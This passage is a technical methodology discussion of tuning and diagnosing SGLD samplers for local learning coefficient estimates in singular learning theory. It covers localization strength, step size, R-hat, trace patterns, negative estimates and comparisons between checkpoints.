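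Cullen and colleagues describe the relationship between γ and the estimate as log-linear across step sizes, but they do not give its slope. They attribute the relationship to the volume of weight space that the sampler can reach, which grows exponentially as γ decreases.

This explanation correctly predicts the direction of the change in the estimates but not its size. A spring of strength γ allows a typical displacement of 1/√γ in each flat direction, so the reachable volume in d dimensions is proportional to γ^(−d/2). The network in the main experiment has about 163,000 weights, so a tenfold change in γ would change the volume by a factor with more than 80,000 digits. The estimates changed by only a few orders of magnitude for most plausible values of γ. The logarithm of the volume doesn't explain the estimates either, since the same tenfold change would shift it by about 187,000, more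 than twice the largest LLC such a network can have.

The quadratic calculation predicts a much gentler dependence. Once γ is larger than nβh in every direction, the ideal estimate becomes

λ_ideal ≈ nβ Σ h_i / (2γ),

so it falls as 1/γ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* derives the same limit for single components of a language model. If both axes are logarithmic, the estimate follows a straight line with a slope of −1.

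The line is shallower before that limit. In the earlier three-weight example at nβ = 100, raising γ from 1 to 10,000 in tenfold steps gives estimates of 0.745, 0.50, 0.255, 0.046 and 0.005. The estimate falls nearly tenfold only in the last step. For any quadratic loss with nonnegative curvatures and a perfect sampler, the slope stays between 0 and −1, so a hundredfold change in the estimate requires at least a hundredfold change in γ. The contribution from quartic directions can fall faster, with a slope approaching −2.

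A straight line alone would not prove that localization dominates. On log-log axes, the estimate can follow a straight line with a slope between 0 and −1 over a wide range of γ if the number of directions with curvature above h falls as a power of h. If the curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the estimate itself falls linearly with log γ. Both relationships could be called log-linear. A log-log slope close to −1 would support the quadratic account, and an estimate that depends exponentially on γ over a wide range would contradict it.

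Chain length also affects what such a sweep can show. The standard settings of Cullen and colleagues are ε = 0.0001, nβ = 30, γ = 5, 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws. If each draw is one step, the chain is too short for the localization term to take effect when γ is below about 14. The estimate should then level off at small γ, at a value that depends on ε. At large γ, the curves for different step sizes should converge until εγ is large enough to cause numerical errors.

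Cullen and colleagues conclude that estimates can be compared with each other only if the sampler settings are held constant, and that they are hard to compare with theoretical values. They also recommend raising nβ before adding any localization. For large language models, however, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* finds that no localization strength works. With standard localization, the sampler moves each weight by several times its own magnitude and changes the model's predictions. When localization is strong enough to preserve the predictions, it determines the sampled distribution and the loss has almost no influence.

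Treating γ as a choice of scale is therefore more useful than searching for its correct value. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) does this for a different LLC estimator, using the localization radius as an index of scale and the chain length as a check on consistency. By the same reasoning, an estimate should change with γ, because γ determines which directions count, but it should stop changing as the chain gets longer.

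### R-hat and selection by smallest variation

Some researchers use a numerical rule instead of judging by eye. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, compared the LLC with measures of degeneracy that take less compute, partly on two grokking tasks. They tried all 25 combinations of five step sizes and five localization strengths on checkpoints from before and after grokking. Each estimate used four chains, with 100 burn-in steps and then 100 draws ten steps apart. They set nβ to m/log m.

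They rejected any combination with an R-hat above 1.10 at either checkpoint. For each remaining combination, they calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by its mean) at both checkpoints and took the larger value. They chose the combination for which this value was smallest, then checked it with about nine times as many sampling steps.

R-hat, also called the Gelman–Rubin statistic, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. For C chains of T draws each, let W be the average variance within a chain and let M be the variance of the C chain means. Then

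R-hat = √[ (T − 1)/T + M/W ].

If the chains no longer depend on their starting points and are sampling the same distribution, their means are close together and R-hat is near 1. A large R-hat means that at least some chains are in different regions. Carroll and colleagues also used R-hat, with the usual thresholds of 1.1 or 1.2.

The statistic is most informative when the chains start far apart, because they then agree only once their starting points no longer affect them. In LLC estimation, every chain starts at w*, so the chains agree at the first step. They then move outwards at similar rates. In a network with many shallow directions, the random differences between directions average out, so the losses of separate chains rise almost together.

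Suppose the running LLC values of four chains all climb in a straight line from 0 to 1, and their means differ by about 2%. The chains have not converged, but with 100 draws R-hat is 0.996, close to its minimum of 0.995. The shared climb lowers R-hat because it increases W, the within-chain variance, without increasing M, the variance of the chain means. Minibatch noise has a similar effect. If single recorded losses scatter by 10 in units of the LLC, as in an earlier example, the chain means can have a standard deviation of 4.7 and still pass the threshold of 1.10. R-hat can reveal that one chain has moved away from the others, but a low value is weak evidence of convergence.

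Selecting the settings with the smallest coefficient of variation also favours a large step size ε and a large localization strength γ, whether or not the resulting estimate is accurate. When the localization term dominates, the relative scatter of the loss hardly depends on γ, but a larger γ makes successive draws less correlated. Ignoring minibatch noise, the coefficient of variation therefore falls roughly as 1/√(εγ).

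Shirodkar and Narayanan found this bias when they tested their own method on linear networks with three weight matrices. They compared three ways of choosing the settings across hidden widths from 16 to 128. Aoyagi's formula gives a coefficient of about 200 for the networks wide enough to represent the target.

| How they chose the settings | ε | γ | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network's settings, reused for all | 0.0001 | 100 | 3.7 to 6.7 |
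| New ε for each network | 0.001 | 100 | 0.16 to 0.50 |
| New ε and γ for each network | varies | mostly 300 to 1,000 | 0.014 to 0.081 |

In the second row, the selected ε was the largest available for every network. In the third, the rule mostly chose large values of γ, and the estimates fell by a further factor of 6 to 11, roughly what the 1/γ prediction gives for a three- to tenfold increase in γ. The first row is harder to interpret. Raising ε at the same γ should not lower an estimate more than tenfold. Elsewhere, Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute the same estimates to ε = 0.001 and γ = 300, which would fit the theory no better, so some other setting probably differed.

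Excessive localization is a better explanation for estimates this far below 200 than the difference between the local and global coefficients, which they give as part of the reason. At a true minimum, the local coefficient cannot be lower than the global one, so it should be at least 200.

A second group of 14 linear networks, with two matrices each and coefficients from 9 to 25, supports this. The variation rule had selected γ = 300 for these networks. When Shirodkar and Narayanan instead tuned the settings to match the known coefficients, they got ε = 0.001 and γ = 5. With these settings, the estimates averaged 99% of the true coefficients and ranged from 61% to 103%. Both choices met the limit on R-hat and the minimum number of effectively independent draws, and both passed the check with a larger budget. These checks could not show which choice was better, because they test how well the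 sampler draws from its target distribution, and γ is part of the definition of that distribution.

The larger budget is still useful for finding chains that stop too early. But at ε = 0.001 and γ = 300, the localization term brings every direction to equilibrium in a few steps, so a longer run corrects little. On the modular-addition transformer, a longer run reduced the sampler's standard deviation from 15.9 to 10.6, but the standard deviation of the estimates across five networks trained from different seeds fell only from about 80 to 76.

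### A sweep procedure

The steps below combine these methods with the quadratic calculations. Nobody has tested the whole sequence against known answers, so each step is listed with what supports it.

1. Run the full script on several linear networks with known coefficients, using the nβ and γ intended for the real model. *Evidence:* these tests expose coding errors and show how much the target settings bias the estimate on those networks.

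2. Choose nβ and keep it fixed. Values between 10 and 150 are common for transformers. *Evidence* that the estimate depends on nβ comes from calculation, but the usual values are largely *habit*.

3. Choose at least three checkpoints, including an early one. *Evidence:* Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings suited to the end of training can fail earlier. The number three is *habit*.

4. Make the batch larger than nβ and the dataset at least 100 times larger than nβ. Repeat one estimate with half the batch size, leaving nβ unchanged. *Evidence:* calculation, supported by the two ablations on regression transformers.

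5. Sweep γ over at least three orders of magnitude, using a small provisional ε and long chains. Plot the estimate against γ with both axes logarithmic, and avoid the region where the slope is close to −1. *Evidence:* calculation, and the strong dependence on γ in the grokking experiment. From the remaining values, take the smallest γ at which chains do not escape. This last rule is *habit*, since no known-answer test has established it.

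6. Sweep ε in steps of about three, holding nβ, γ and the total sampling time fixed. Take the largest ε on the plateau. The acceptance probability can narrow the range beforehand. *Evidence:* calculation supports the fixed sampling time. The plateau rule has a sound rationale, but its use on transformers is mostly *habit*.

7. Run chains about ten times longer at the chosen settings. If the estimate keeps rising, either lengthen all the chains or accept a larger γ and report the change of scale. *Evidence:* calculation shows that a plateau in ε can hide unsettled directions. The factor of ten is *habit*.

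8. Run at least four chains and use R-hat to find chains that disagree. The number of chains and the threshold of 1.1 are *habit*. Do not choose γ by the smallest variation. *Evidence:* the audit on linear networks, where that rule selected springs that were too strong.

9. Fix all the settings before the main measurements, and publish the estimates for neighbouring values of nβ and γ as well as the chosen ones. *Evidence:* both calculation and the γ sweep show that a single number has little meaning without its target settings.

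## Reading traces, negative estimates and divergence

Most steps of that sweep end with someone looking at a plot and deciding whether a chain went well. The basic plot is the loss trace, the loss recorded at each step of a chain. The LLC trace is the running estimate computed from those losses. Hoogland and colleagues update it one step at a time:

λ̂_t = [(t − 1) λ̂_(t−1) + nβ (L(w_t) − L_n(w*))] / t, starting from λ̂_0 = 0.

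Here L(w_t) is the loss recorded at step t. They average the update over chains and plot the result on top of the individual chains' traces, so that a single bad chain is easy to see.

The loss trace shows the chain's current behavior better than the LLC trace, which is smoother but reacts slowly because it averages over every step so far. If the loss approaches its final level exponentially, then after ten settling times the loss trace is flat to within 0.005%, while the LLC trace is still 10% too low and climbing. The averaging can also hide a sudden drop in the loss. If a 1,000-step chain has an estimate of 50 at step 900 and then drops to a loss that would by itself give an estimate of −15, the LLC trace ends at 43.5, which looks like a small dip.

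The loss trace usually needs smoothing first, because minibatch noise can be as large as the rise in loss. A moving average over a few dozen steps makes the rise visible.

### Four patterns in the loss trace

| Pattern | Usual cause | First remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes or runaway growth | Step too large for the steepest direction | Smaller ε | More steps |
| Rise that doesn't level off | Shallow directions still settling | More steps | Compute |
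| Drop below the starting loss | Weak localization, or w* is not a minimum | Larger γ or smaller ε | Distorted target, or more steps |
| Rise, then steady fluctuation | A settled chain, or something that resembles one | Check before accepting | A few extra runs |

On a quadratic loss, a chain diverges when εa exceeds 4 in the steepest direction, where a is the total stiffness. At εa = 5, the loss grows 2.25-fold per step and overflows a 32-bit number after about 110 steps. The failure is easier to misread near the limit. At exactly εa = 4, each such direction adds 2 to the estimate at every step, so the trace climbs in a straight line, as if the chain needed more time. Halving ε distinguishes the two cases, because the unstable direction then levels off almost at once, whereas a chain that needs more time climbs more slowly than before.

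Whether a chain diverges also depends on which weights it moves. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports that chains with γ = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁴ diverged when they moved all of Pythia-1B's weights or those of one of its feed-forward (MLP) blocks. It does not report divergence for single attention heads.

In a **slow rise**, the chain is stable but stops before its shallow directions have spread out, so the estimate is too low. If the curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the chain length lets about the same number of new directions spread out. The loss then rises about as much between steps 2,000 and 4,000 as it did between steps 100 and 200. This can be hard to see on a plot with a linear step axis, where the trace seems to level off. On a logarithmic step axis, the same trace is a straight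 upward line.

In an **escape**, the chain leaves the starting region and reaches a lower loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) shows a typical trace, which fluctuates above the starting loss for a while, then falls below it and stays there. The paper attributes this to a badly chosen step size, while Hoogland and colleagues attribute it to a localization term that is too weak. Both explanations can be right, since a larger step size takes the chain further in the same number of steps and a weaker localization term does less to pull it back.

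**A healthy trace.** In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, a good trace rises above the loss at w* and then fluctuates randomly around a stable mean. Several bad chains fit this description too:

- A frozen chain is flat because it has hardly moved. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* warns that a very small step can give an LLC estimate near zero for this reason.
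- A chain under a very strong spring levels off quickly, at a height that depends mostly on γ.
- A chain that has wrecked the network can level off near the loss of random guessing.

The last case occurred in the main Pythia-1B sweep. Full-model chains at the final checkpoint had an average loss of 10.56 on closing brackets, compared with 1.38 for the original network. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give 10.83.

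As a control, the researchers also repeated the chains with the same random noise but removed the loss gradient from the update. The average loss was then 11.59, so nearly all of the rise came from noise, and the gradient reduced it only slightly. Anyone who is suspicious of a flat trace can run the same control. If removing the gradient hardly changes the trace, the loss has little effect on the sampled distribution.

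### How the remedies conflict

Suppose a loss has a steep direction of curvature 100 and a shallow one of curvature 0.01, and is sampled at nβ = 100 and γ = 1. Keeping the step-size error in the steep direction to about 11% requires ε = 0.00004. The shallow direction then takes 12,500 steps to settle, so the trace of a 2,000-step chain will still be rising at the end.

Raising γ to 100 levels the trace without fixing the estimate, because it removes almost all of the shallow direction's contribution. That direction now settles in about 250 steps, but its contribution to a perfect estimate falls from 0.25 to 0.005.

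Raising ε would speed up sampling in the shallow direction but increase the error in the steep one, and the chain diverges if ε exceeds 0.0004. Lowering nβ would allow a larger step, but the chain would then sample at a higher loss. A longer chain is the only remedy that changes neither the target distribution nor the step-size error.

Escapes create a similar conflict. Chen and colleagues found that a smaller step size helps but requires more steps. If w* is a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, the chain may still escape during those extra steps. With downward curvature 0.1, nβ = 587 and γ = 0.1, a displacement grows by a factor of e every 680 steps at ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵, and every 68,000 steps at ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷. A chain of 10,000 steps escapes easily at the larger step size. At the smaller one, it has barely started to leave when the run ends, and a long enough run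 would still escape.

Sometimes no combination of ε, nβ and γ works with the existing number of steps and batch size. The susceptibilities paper increased both when it could not find values that gave healthy traces at every checkpoint selected for tuning. It then inspected the traces again after the final runs, which covered all checkpoints.

### Negative estimates in the toy model of superposition

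The LLC cannot be negative, but the estimate is negative whenever the chain's average loss is below L_n(w*). The best-documented case is in the toy model of superposition that Chen and colleagues studied, a small autoencoder trained to compress six features into two hidden dimensions and reconstruct them. Each feature has a vector in the plane, and at many critical points of the loss (where its gradient is zero) these vectors form a regular polygon.

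During training, the network moves from one of these critical points to another. Chen and colleagues used one set of sampler settings to estimate the LLC along the way, because they could not know in advance which critical points a run would visit. Some estimates at high-loss critical points were negative. The traces showed that chains had moved from the starting polygon to a different arrangement with lower loss.

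They then returned to known critical points and tuned the sampler for each group of three points with similar losses. They ran ten chains of 10,000 steps from every critical point, with a dataset size of 5,000 and γ = 0.1, and threw away any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point. They picked the step size by hand so that most chains in the group passed this test. The table shows four of the groups, with standard deviations across the surviving chains in brackets.

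| Group | ε | Estimates | Exact LLCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon variants with the lowest estimates | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00 (0.00), 0.54 (0.16), 1.00 (0.54) | Not known |
| 4-gons with one of their four features switched off | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.99 (0.35), 3.39 (0.65), 4.10 (0.65) | Not known |
| Standard 4-gons | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.30 (0.04), 5.76 (1.53), 6.20 (0.99) | Not known |
| 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.71 (0.85), 9.91 (1.27), 9.03 (0.59) | 7, 8.5, 8.5 |

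The 5⁺-gon is a 5-gon whose unused sixth feature has a positive bias. In the last row, where exact values exist, the estimates are 6% to 17% too high. Chen and colleagues conclude that the order of the estimates agrees with theory and that the estimates are close to the theoretical values at low-loss critical points.

The chain test makes negative estimates rare, but it also pushes the average up, because the chains it discards for finding lower loss are the ones with the lowest estimates. The test is also much stricter at very degenerate points. By the gamma distribution from the first section, a chain with λ = 8.5 has 5% of its samples within about 4.3/nβ of the minimum loss, while a chain with λ = ½ has 5% within about 0.002/nβ. An error in the starting loss that is too small to disqualify the first chain could therefore disqualify the second, even if it had not escaped.

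The step sizes differ by a factor of 100, but every chain runs for the same number of steps. At the largest step size, a chain has time to settle in any direction with total stiffness above 2, while at the smallest it has time only in directions with total stiffness above 200. Some of the low estimates in the first row may therefore come from chains that hardly moved.

### A slope at the starting point

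A chain can also reach lower loss without escaping to another basin, if w* is on a slope. Take a direction in which the loss is flat apart from a constant slope g, so that L_n(w) = L_n(w*) + gx. The local posterior along it is proportional to

exp(−nβgx − (γ/2)x²),

which is a Gaussian with variance 1/γ and mean −nβg/γ. The average change in loss is g times that mean, or −nβg²/γ. Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

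−(nβg)²/γ.

With many flat directions, g² becomes ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient's component in those directions. But in a direction with upward curvature h, the loss can fall by at most g²/(2h).

The formula assumes that the chain runs long enough for the spring to affect its movement. Before then, the average displacement after t steps is about −nβgεt/2, and the contribution is −(nβg)²εt/2. A short chain therefore somewhat reduces the effect of a slope, as a strong spring does.

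The two sets of regression transformers had similar protection against a slope, despite different settings. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ and γ both to about 67, so a slope lowers the estimate by up to 67‖g‖². Carroll and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, which would lower it by 90,000‖g‖² in the long run. But they recorded losses only from step 2,500 to step 4,000, at ε = 0.00005, so the slope lowers their estimate by about 73‖g‖².

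When the slope of the loss dominates the sampler's movement, estimates can turn negative, as most did on Pythia-1B. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* tested the usual settings on six choices of weights at four checkpoints, with γ = 100 and 160 updates. At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the median was −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700.

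Divided by nβ, these medians correspond to drops in loss of 0.27 and 0.32. The loss fell because the sampler was fine-tuning the network. Pythia learned to continue text, and where the test counts a closing bracket as correct, an opening bracket is often a legal continuation too. The checkpoint is therefore not a minimum of the bracket loss, and a chain can quickly reach a lower loss.

The gradient part of each update mattered even though it was at most a few thousandths of the size of the noise. The noise is spread over millions of weights and is almost entirely perpendicular to the gradient. The gradient part always points downhill, so its effect accumulates.

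One way to remove the slope is to change the loss. For their later measurements, the same researchers replaced the bracket loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ, from the checkpoint's own predictions. This divergence is zero at w* and never negative, so w* is an exact minimum and the estimate cannot be negative. Furman and Lau did the equivalent for linear networks during training, replacing the outputs in the data with the network's own outputs at each checkpoint. With either change, the estimate instead measures how tightly the network's current function constrains its weights, whether or not that function solves the task well.

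### Errors in the baseline loss

The estimator subtracts a baseline, L_n(w*), and multiplies any error in it by nβ. If the baseline is 0.01 too high, the estimate is 0.3 too low at nβ = 30 and 724 too low at nβ = 72,382. Every chain shares the same baseline, so running more chains doesn't reduce the error, and the spread between chains doesn't reflect it.

Computing the baseline on a single minibatch, as in the formula first printed for the linear-network benchmark, is one source of error. Similar errors arise if the baseline and the chain use different data, or if dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) is active for only one of them. Low-precision arithmetic can also cause errors at large nβ, since the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent losses between 2 and 4 only in steps of 1/64.

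Estimators based on the variance of the loss need no baseline. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* tests this approach on the losses u² and u²v², after adding a hidden constant and random evaluation noise. It uses exact gradients, so the only other noise comes from the sampler. At its inverse temperature of 10,000, a baseline error of 0.0001 would shift the ordinary estimate by 1, twice the true LLC of either loss.

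Changing nβ while holding the other settings fixed helps identify the cause of a negative estimate. A baseline error, or an escape to a basin of fixed lower loss, gives a contribution proportional to nβ, while a slope in a flat direction gives one proportional to (nβ)². In the Pythia test, nβ rose 2.7-fold and the median estimate became 3.2 times as negative, which is closer to scaling with nβ than with (nβ)². That would fit chains that had already achieved most of the reduction in loss they could reach.

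### Why estimates away from a minimum often look sensible

Most checkpoints during training are not minima, so strictly speaking they have no LLC, and chains started there might move to lower loss and give negative estimates. Chen and colleagues still obtained mostly sensible curves over training, and Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable ones once localization was strong enough.

Hoogland and colleagues find little surprising about the estimator working when w* is close to a minimum, since it also worked on linear networks at weights found by training. They are surprised that it works far from any minimum, and leave this as an open problem. They suggest that the estimate may be for a different loss function, one that changes during training and has a critical point at the current weights. Chen and Murfet's effective loss is a more specific version of this idea.

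Part of the answer may be simpler. To first order in ε, the expected change in loss at the first step of a chain is

(ε/2)(tr H − nβ‖g‖²),

where tr H is the sum of all the curvatures at w* and g is now the full gradient. Noise raises the loss in proportion to the first term, and the drift lowers it in proportion to the second. The trace therefore starts by rising whenever tr H is greater than nβ‖g‖². If tr H is 1,000, that allows a gradient of length up to 5.8 at nβ = 30, but only 0.12 at nβ = 72,382. In a large network with many curved directions, a short chain at a high temperature can easily give a positive estimate on a slope. The strong localization that Hoogland and colleagues recommend then limits how far the chain can drift later.

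This explains the sign of the estimates but not their usefulness, because it doesn't explain why the curves have plateaus and turning points that coincide with changes in what the network can do. A positive, stable estimate at such a checkpoint is also no evidence that the volume law holds there, since it could mostly reflect the sum of the curvatures.

### Chain length and burn-in

The localization term takes about 1/(εγ) steps to affect a flat direction. In a much shorter chain, the weights follow a random walk along that direction whose variance grows by about ε per step, so the number of steps determines how far they move. The table compares this localization time with the length of published chains. The last two columns give the typical displacement per flat direction at the end of the chain and in the long run.

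| Experiment | 1/(εγ) | Steps | At the end | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression transformers | 50 | 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model | 10 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, first experiment | 67 | 500 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The same work, second experiment | 2,000 | 400 | 0.43 | 1 |
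| Chen and colleagues, largest step | 200,000 | 10,000 | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, smallest step | 20 million | 10,000 | 0.07 | 3.2 |
| Furman and Lau, linear networks during training | 1 million | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2 million | 4,000 | 0.45 | 10 |

In the first three rows, γ controls how far the chain spreads. In the last four, γ has almost no effect, and doubling the number of steps would increase the displacement by about 40%. Carroll and colleagues' chains would need to be hundreds of times longer for the localization term to limit their spread.

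Burn-in has to cover the slow part of the rise. If the loss approaches its final level with settling time s, averaging over a chain of length 4s gives an estimate 25% too low, and discarding the first half reduces the shortfall to 6%. The smoothed loss trace is the best guide for choosing the cutoff, since the LLC trace lags behind it.

The fraction of steps discarded varies widely between papers. Hoogland and colleagues discarded 1,000 of 5,000 steps for their regression transformers. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* discarded 9,728 of 10,240 steps in one experiment and 1,800 of 2,000 in another. Keeping so few draws makes each chain noisier, but using 12 and 16 chains partly offsets this.

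If the loss is still rising during sampling, the estimate depends on which draws are averaged. In the main Pythia-1B sweep, 90.5% of 20,654 measurements on single components had a higher loss in the second half of the 60 retained draws than in the first. Averaging only the retained draws, instead of all the updates, raised the estimate by a median factor of 1.89 (among estimates above 0.1). For a chain of 160 updates, a settled loss would give a factor near 1 and a loss rising in a straight line would give 1.6, so these chains were far from settled. Even so, the two averages ranked the components almost identically, with a median correlation of 0.994.

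### What "converged" can mean

A level loss trace shows that the directions that dominate the loss have settled. The chain may still not have sampled the whole local posterior, even if R-hat is low. If the chain is much shorter than 1/(εγ) steps, it cannot have fully sampled the posterior in the flat directions.

The difference doesn't matter if the unsettled directions are completely flat, since they add nothing to the loss however far the chain moves, but it does if they curve slightly or stop being flat further out. A longer run tests for this directly. Changing γ tenfold is a useful second test. If the estimate stays the same, the localization term was not what kept the chain local, and the estimate describes a region whose size depends on ε and the number of steps.

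A chain can also converge fully and still give an estimate far from the LLC. The later Pythia-1B measurements used a Metropolis sampler instead of SGLD. Like MALA, it corrects for step size by rejecting some moves. Each proposal keeps 44% of the current displacement and adds fresh noise, so the chain's position along flat directions stops depending on its starting point within a few accepted moves. The chains started at random points instead of at w*, which makes agreement between them more informative, and the sampler evaluated every proposal using the loss on the complete fixed batch.

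All 288 measurements passed a four-chain convergence check. But when the researchers doubled or halved the temperature or the localization radius on a panel of 18 components, the estimates changed in proportion to nβ/γ, with a median deviation within 3.6%. A quadratic loss behaves this way when the localization term dominates, and the estimate then measures total curvature instead of counting constrained directions.

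## Comparing checkpoints of one training run

Researchers usually use one group of sampler settings for every checkpoint of a training run. Hoogland and colleagues did this for each of their transformers, and Carroll and colleagues used the same settings across several runs. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* uses one group of settings for attention heads and another for MLP blocks in its sweep over Pythia's training.

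The basic reason to keep γ and ε fixed across checkpoints is that they affect the estimate so strongly that changing them partway through would look like a change in the network. Many researchers also hope that any bias is the same at every checkpoint, so that the curve has the right shape even if its height is wrong. But the bias depends on the loss's curvature, slope and gradient noise, which can all change during training.

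Even under the first argument, only estimates with the same settings are comparable. In the Pythia sweep, chains for heads and MLP blocks both ran for 160 updates, but ε was 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for heads and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for MLP blocks. Injected noise caused most of the chains' movement, so a head would get an estimate about 1.7 times that of an MLP block with the same total curvature. A reader can therefore follow either curve over time but can't meaningfully compare their heights.

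### How curvature changes the bias

In the quadratic model, every curved direction contributes ½ to the true local learning coefficient, however steep it is. The table shows the estimated contributions at nβ = 100 and γ = 1.

| Curvature | Perfect sampler | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 2.01 |
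| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | diverges |

Suppose a steep direction's curvature rises from 1 to 3 during training. At ε = 0.01, its contribution to the estimated LLC rises from about 0.66 to about 2.0. With 1,000 such directions, the estimate would rise by about 1,350, although the degeneracy of the loss hasn't changed. At ε = 0.001, the same change in curvature raises the contribution by only 6%.

Keeping ε fixed keeps the step-size bias roughly constant only if the bias starts small. For example, an 11% bias in a steep direction grows to about 25% when the curvature doubles.

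Localization causes a similar problem in shallow directions, and a smaller step size can't correct it because it occurs even with a perfect sampler. At the same nβ and γ, a direction whose curvature rises from 0.001 to 0.1 contributes 0.045 to the estimate at the earlier checkpoint and 0.45 at the later one.

Both errors make the estimate rise and fall with curvature, so a measured LLC curve might simply follow the curvature. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the sum of the curvatures and the largest curvature throughout the training of a regression transformer. Both measures rose with the LLC early in the second of five training stages, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Around step 120,000, the curvature began to rise again during a stage in which the LLC was falling.

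In those two periods, the change in the steep directions would have moved the LLC estimate in the opposite direction from the one observed, so it can't explain the LLC curve. This is good evidence that the curve isn't just a product of step-size bias. It is weaker evidence about the localization error, because the steepest directions dominate both curvature measures and shallow directions may have changed differently.

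### Changes in slope and gradient noise

Single-example gradients often become smaller as a network fits its training data, which reduces the minibatch bias. At ε = 0.01, nβ = 100 and a batch size of 100, lowering the gradient variance from 1 to 0.1 reduces the chain's excess variance from 25% to 2.5%, so the estimate falls by 18% even if the curvature and the true LLC stay the same.

A shrinking slope has the opposite effect. A slope at w* lowers the estimate, so the estimate rises as training reduces the slope.

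*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* provides a useful test because it applies the ordinary estimator and one based on the variance of the loss to the same chains. A slope in a flat direction raises the variance-based estimate by the same amount that it lowers the ordinary one. The experiment followed five small networks through 100 epochs of training on MNIST, with nβ = 10,000. The table gives averages over the networks.

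| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with each checkpoint's own baseline | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Variance-based, corrected for minibatch noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |
| Ordinary, with a baseline from the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |

Up to epoch 40, the ordinary estimate rose steeply while the variance-based one fell. A shrinking slope would produce this pattern, so the early rise is poor evidence of a rising LLC. Between epochs 40 and 100 both estimates rose, which is better evidence. But after subtracting the change in loss that a straight slope would cause, the late change in the variance-based estimate was −65, with a standard deviation of 119 across networks. The slope may therefore still affect the estimates late in training.

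Each checkpoint needs its own baseline, because a curve with a fixed baseline mostly tracks the training loss. In the last row, the baseline is fixed at the lowest loss that the chains found around the final checkpoint, and the late rise of 121 becomes a fall of 412. The training loss fell by about 0.053 over those epochs, and multiplying this by nβ gives 533, which accounts for the whole difference.

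γ also fell as the weights of these networks grew, because the width of the localization term was a fixed multiple of the root-mean-square weight. If the weights grew by 20%, γ would fall by 31%, and the estimate could rise by up to 44% where localization dominates. Such a rule may suit a network whose weights change in scale, but anyone plotting the LLC should plot γ beside it.

### Settings that work only at the end of training

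Hoogland and colleagues checked their settings on earlier checkpoints because chains can diverge there. They attribute the divergence to a more complex loss geometry earlier in training. In the quadratic model, higher curvature would cause it. In the table above, ε = 0.01 gives a stable chain at curvature 1 but not at curvature 4.

Curvature can peak before the end of training. In the regression transformer, it peaked around step 20,000 and then fell. Checkpoints near such a peak are good ones to include when choosing ε. Other groups also test several checkpoints before fixing their settings. Shirodkar and Narayanan, for example, used one from before grokking and one from after.

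If chains diverge at some checkpoints, it is better to reduce ε for the whole run and increase the number of steps in proportion than to leave those points off the graph. Neighbouring checkpoints probably have curvatures just below the stability limit, so their estimates are finite but much too high. At curvature 3.5 and ε = 0.01, for example, a direction contributes about 4.1 to the estimate. If only the diverged points were removed, the graph would show a false peak with a gap in the middle.

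### Common random seeds

Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before estimating the LLC at each checkpoint. With a constant batch size, chains at different checkpoints then receive the same sequence of minibatches and the same injected noise. The resulting LLC curve was smoother than one with a new seed at every checkpoint, but had the same overall shape. The difference was hard to see except near the end of training.

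The quadratic model explains why this works. If a direction has total stiffness a₁ at one checkpoint and a₂ at another, the same noise moves both chains along similar paths. For long chains with small steps, this multiplies the random error in the difference between the two estimates by

|a₁ − a₂| / (a₁ + a₂),

compared with using separate seeds. A 10% change in stiffness makes the error about 21 times smaller, while a threefold change only halves it. Common seeds are therefore most useful for neighbouring checkpoints, where the network has changed little. The formula assumes that the steep and shallow directions stay the same. If they rotate between checkpoints, the benefit is smaller.

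Common seeds don't remove bias, because the average result over all possible noise sequences stays the same at each checkpoint. In the example with ε = 0.01, they would make the false rise from 0.66 to 2.0 look less noisy. They don't remove the random error in the curve's height either. Much of that error is shared by neighbouring checkpoints, so a smooth curve can still be too high or too low over a long stretch. Recomputing the whole curve with a second common seed would show how much it depends on the seed.

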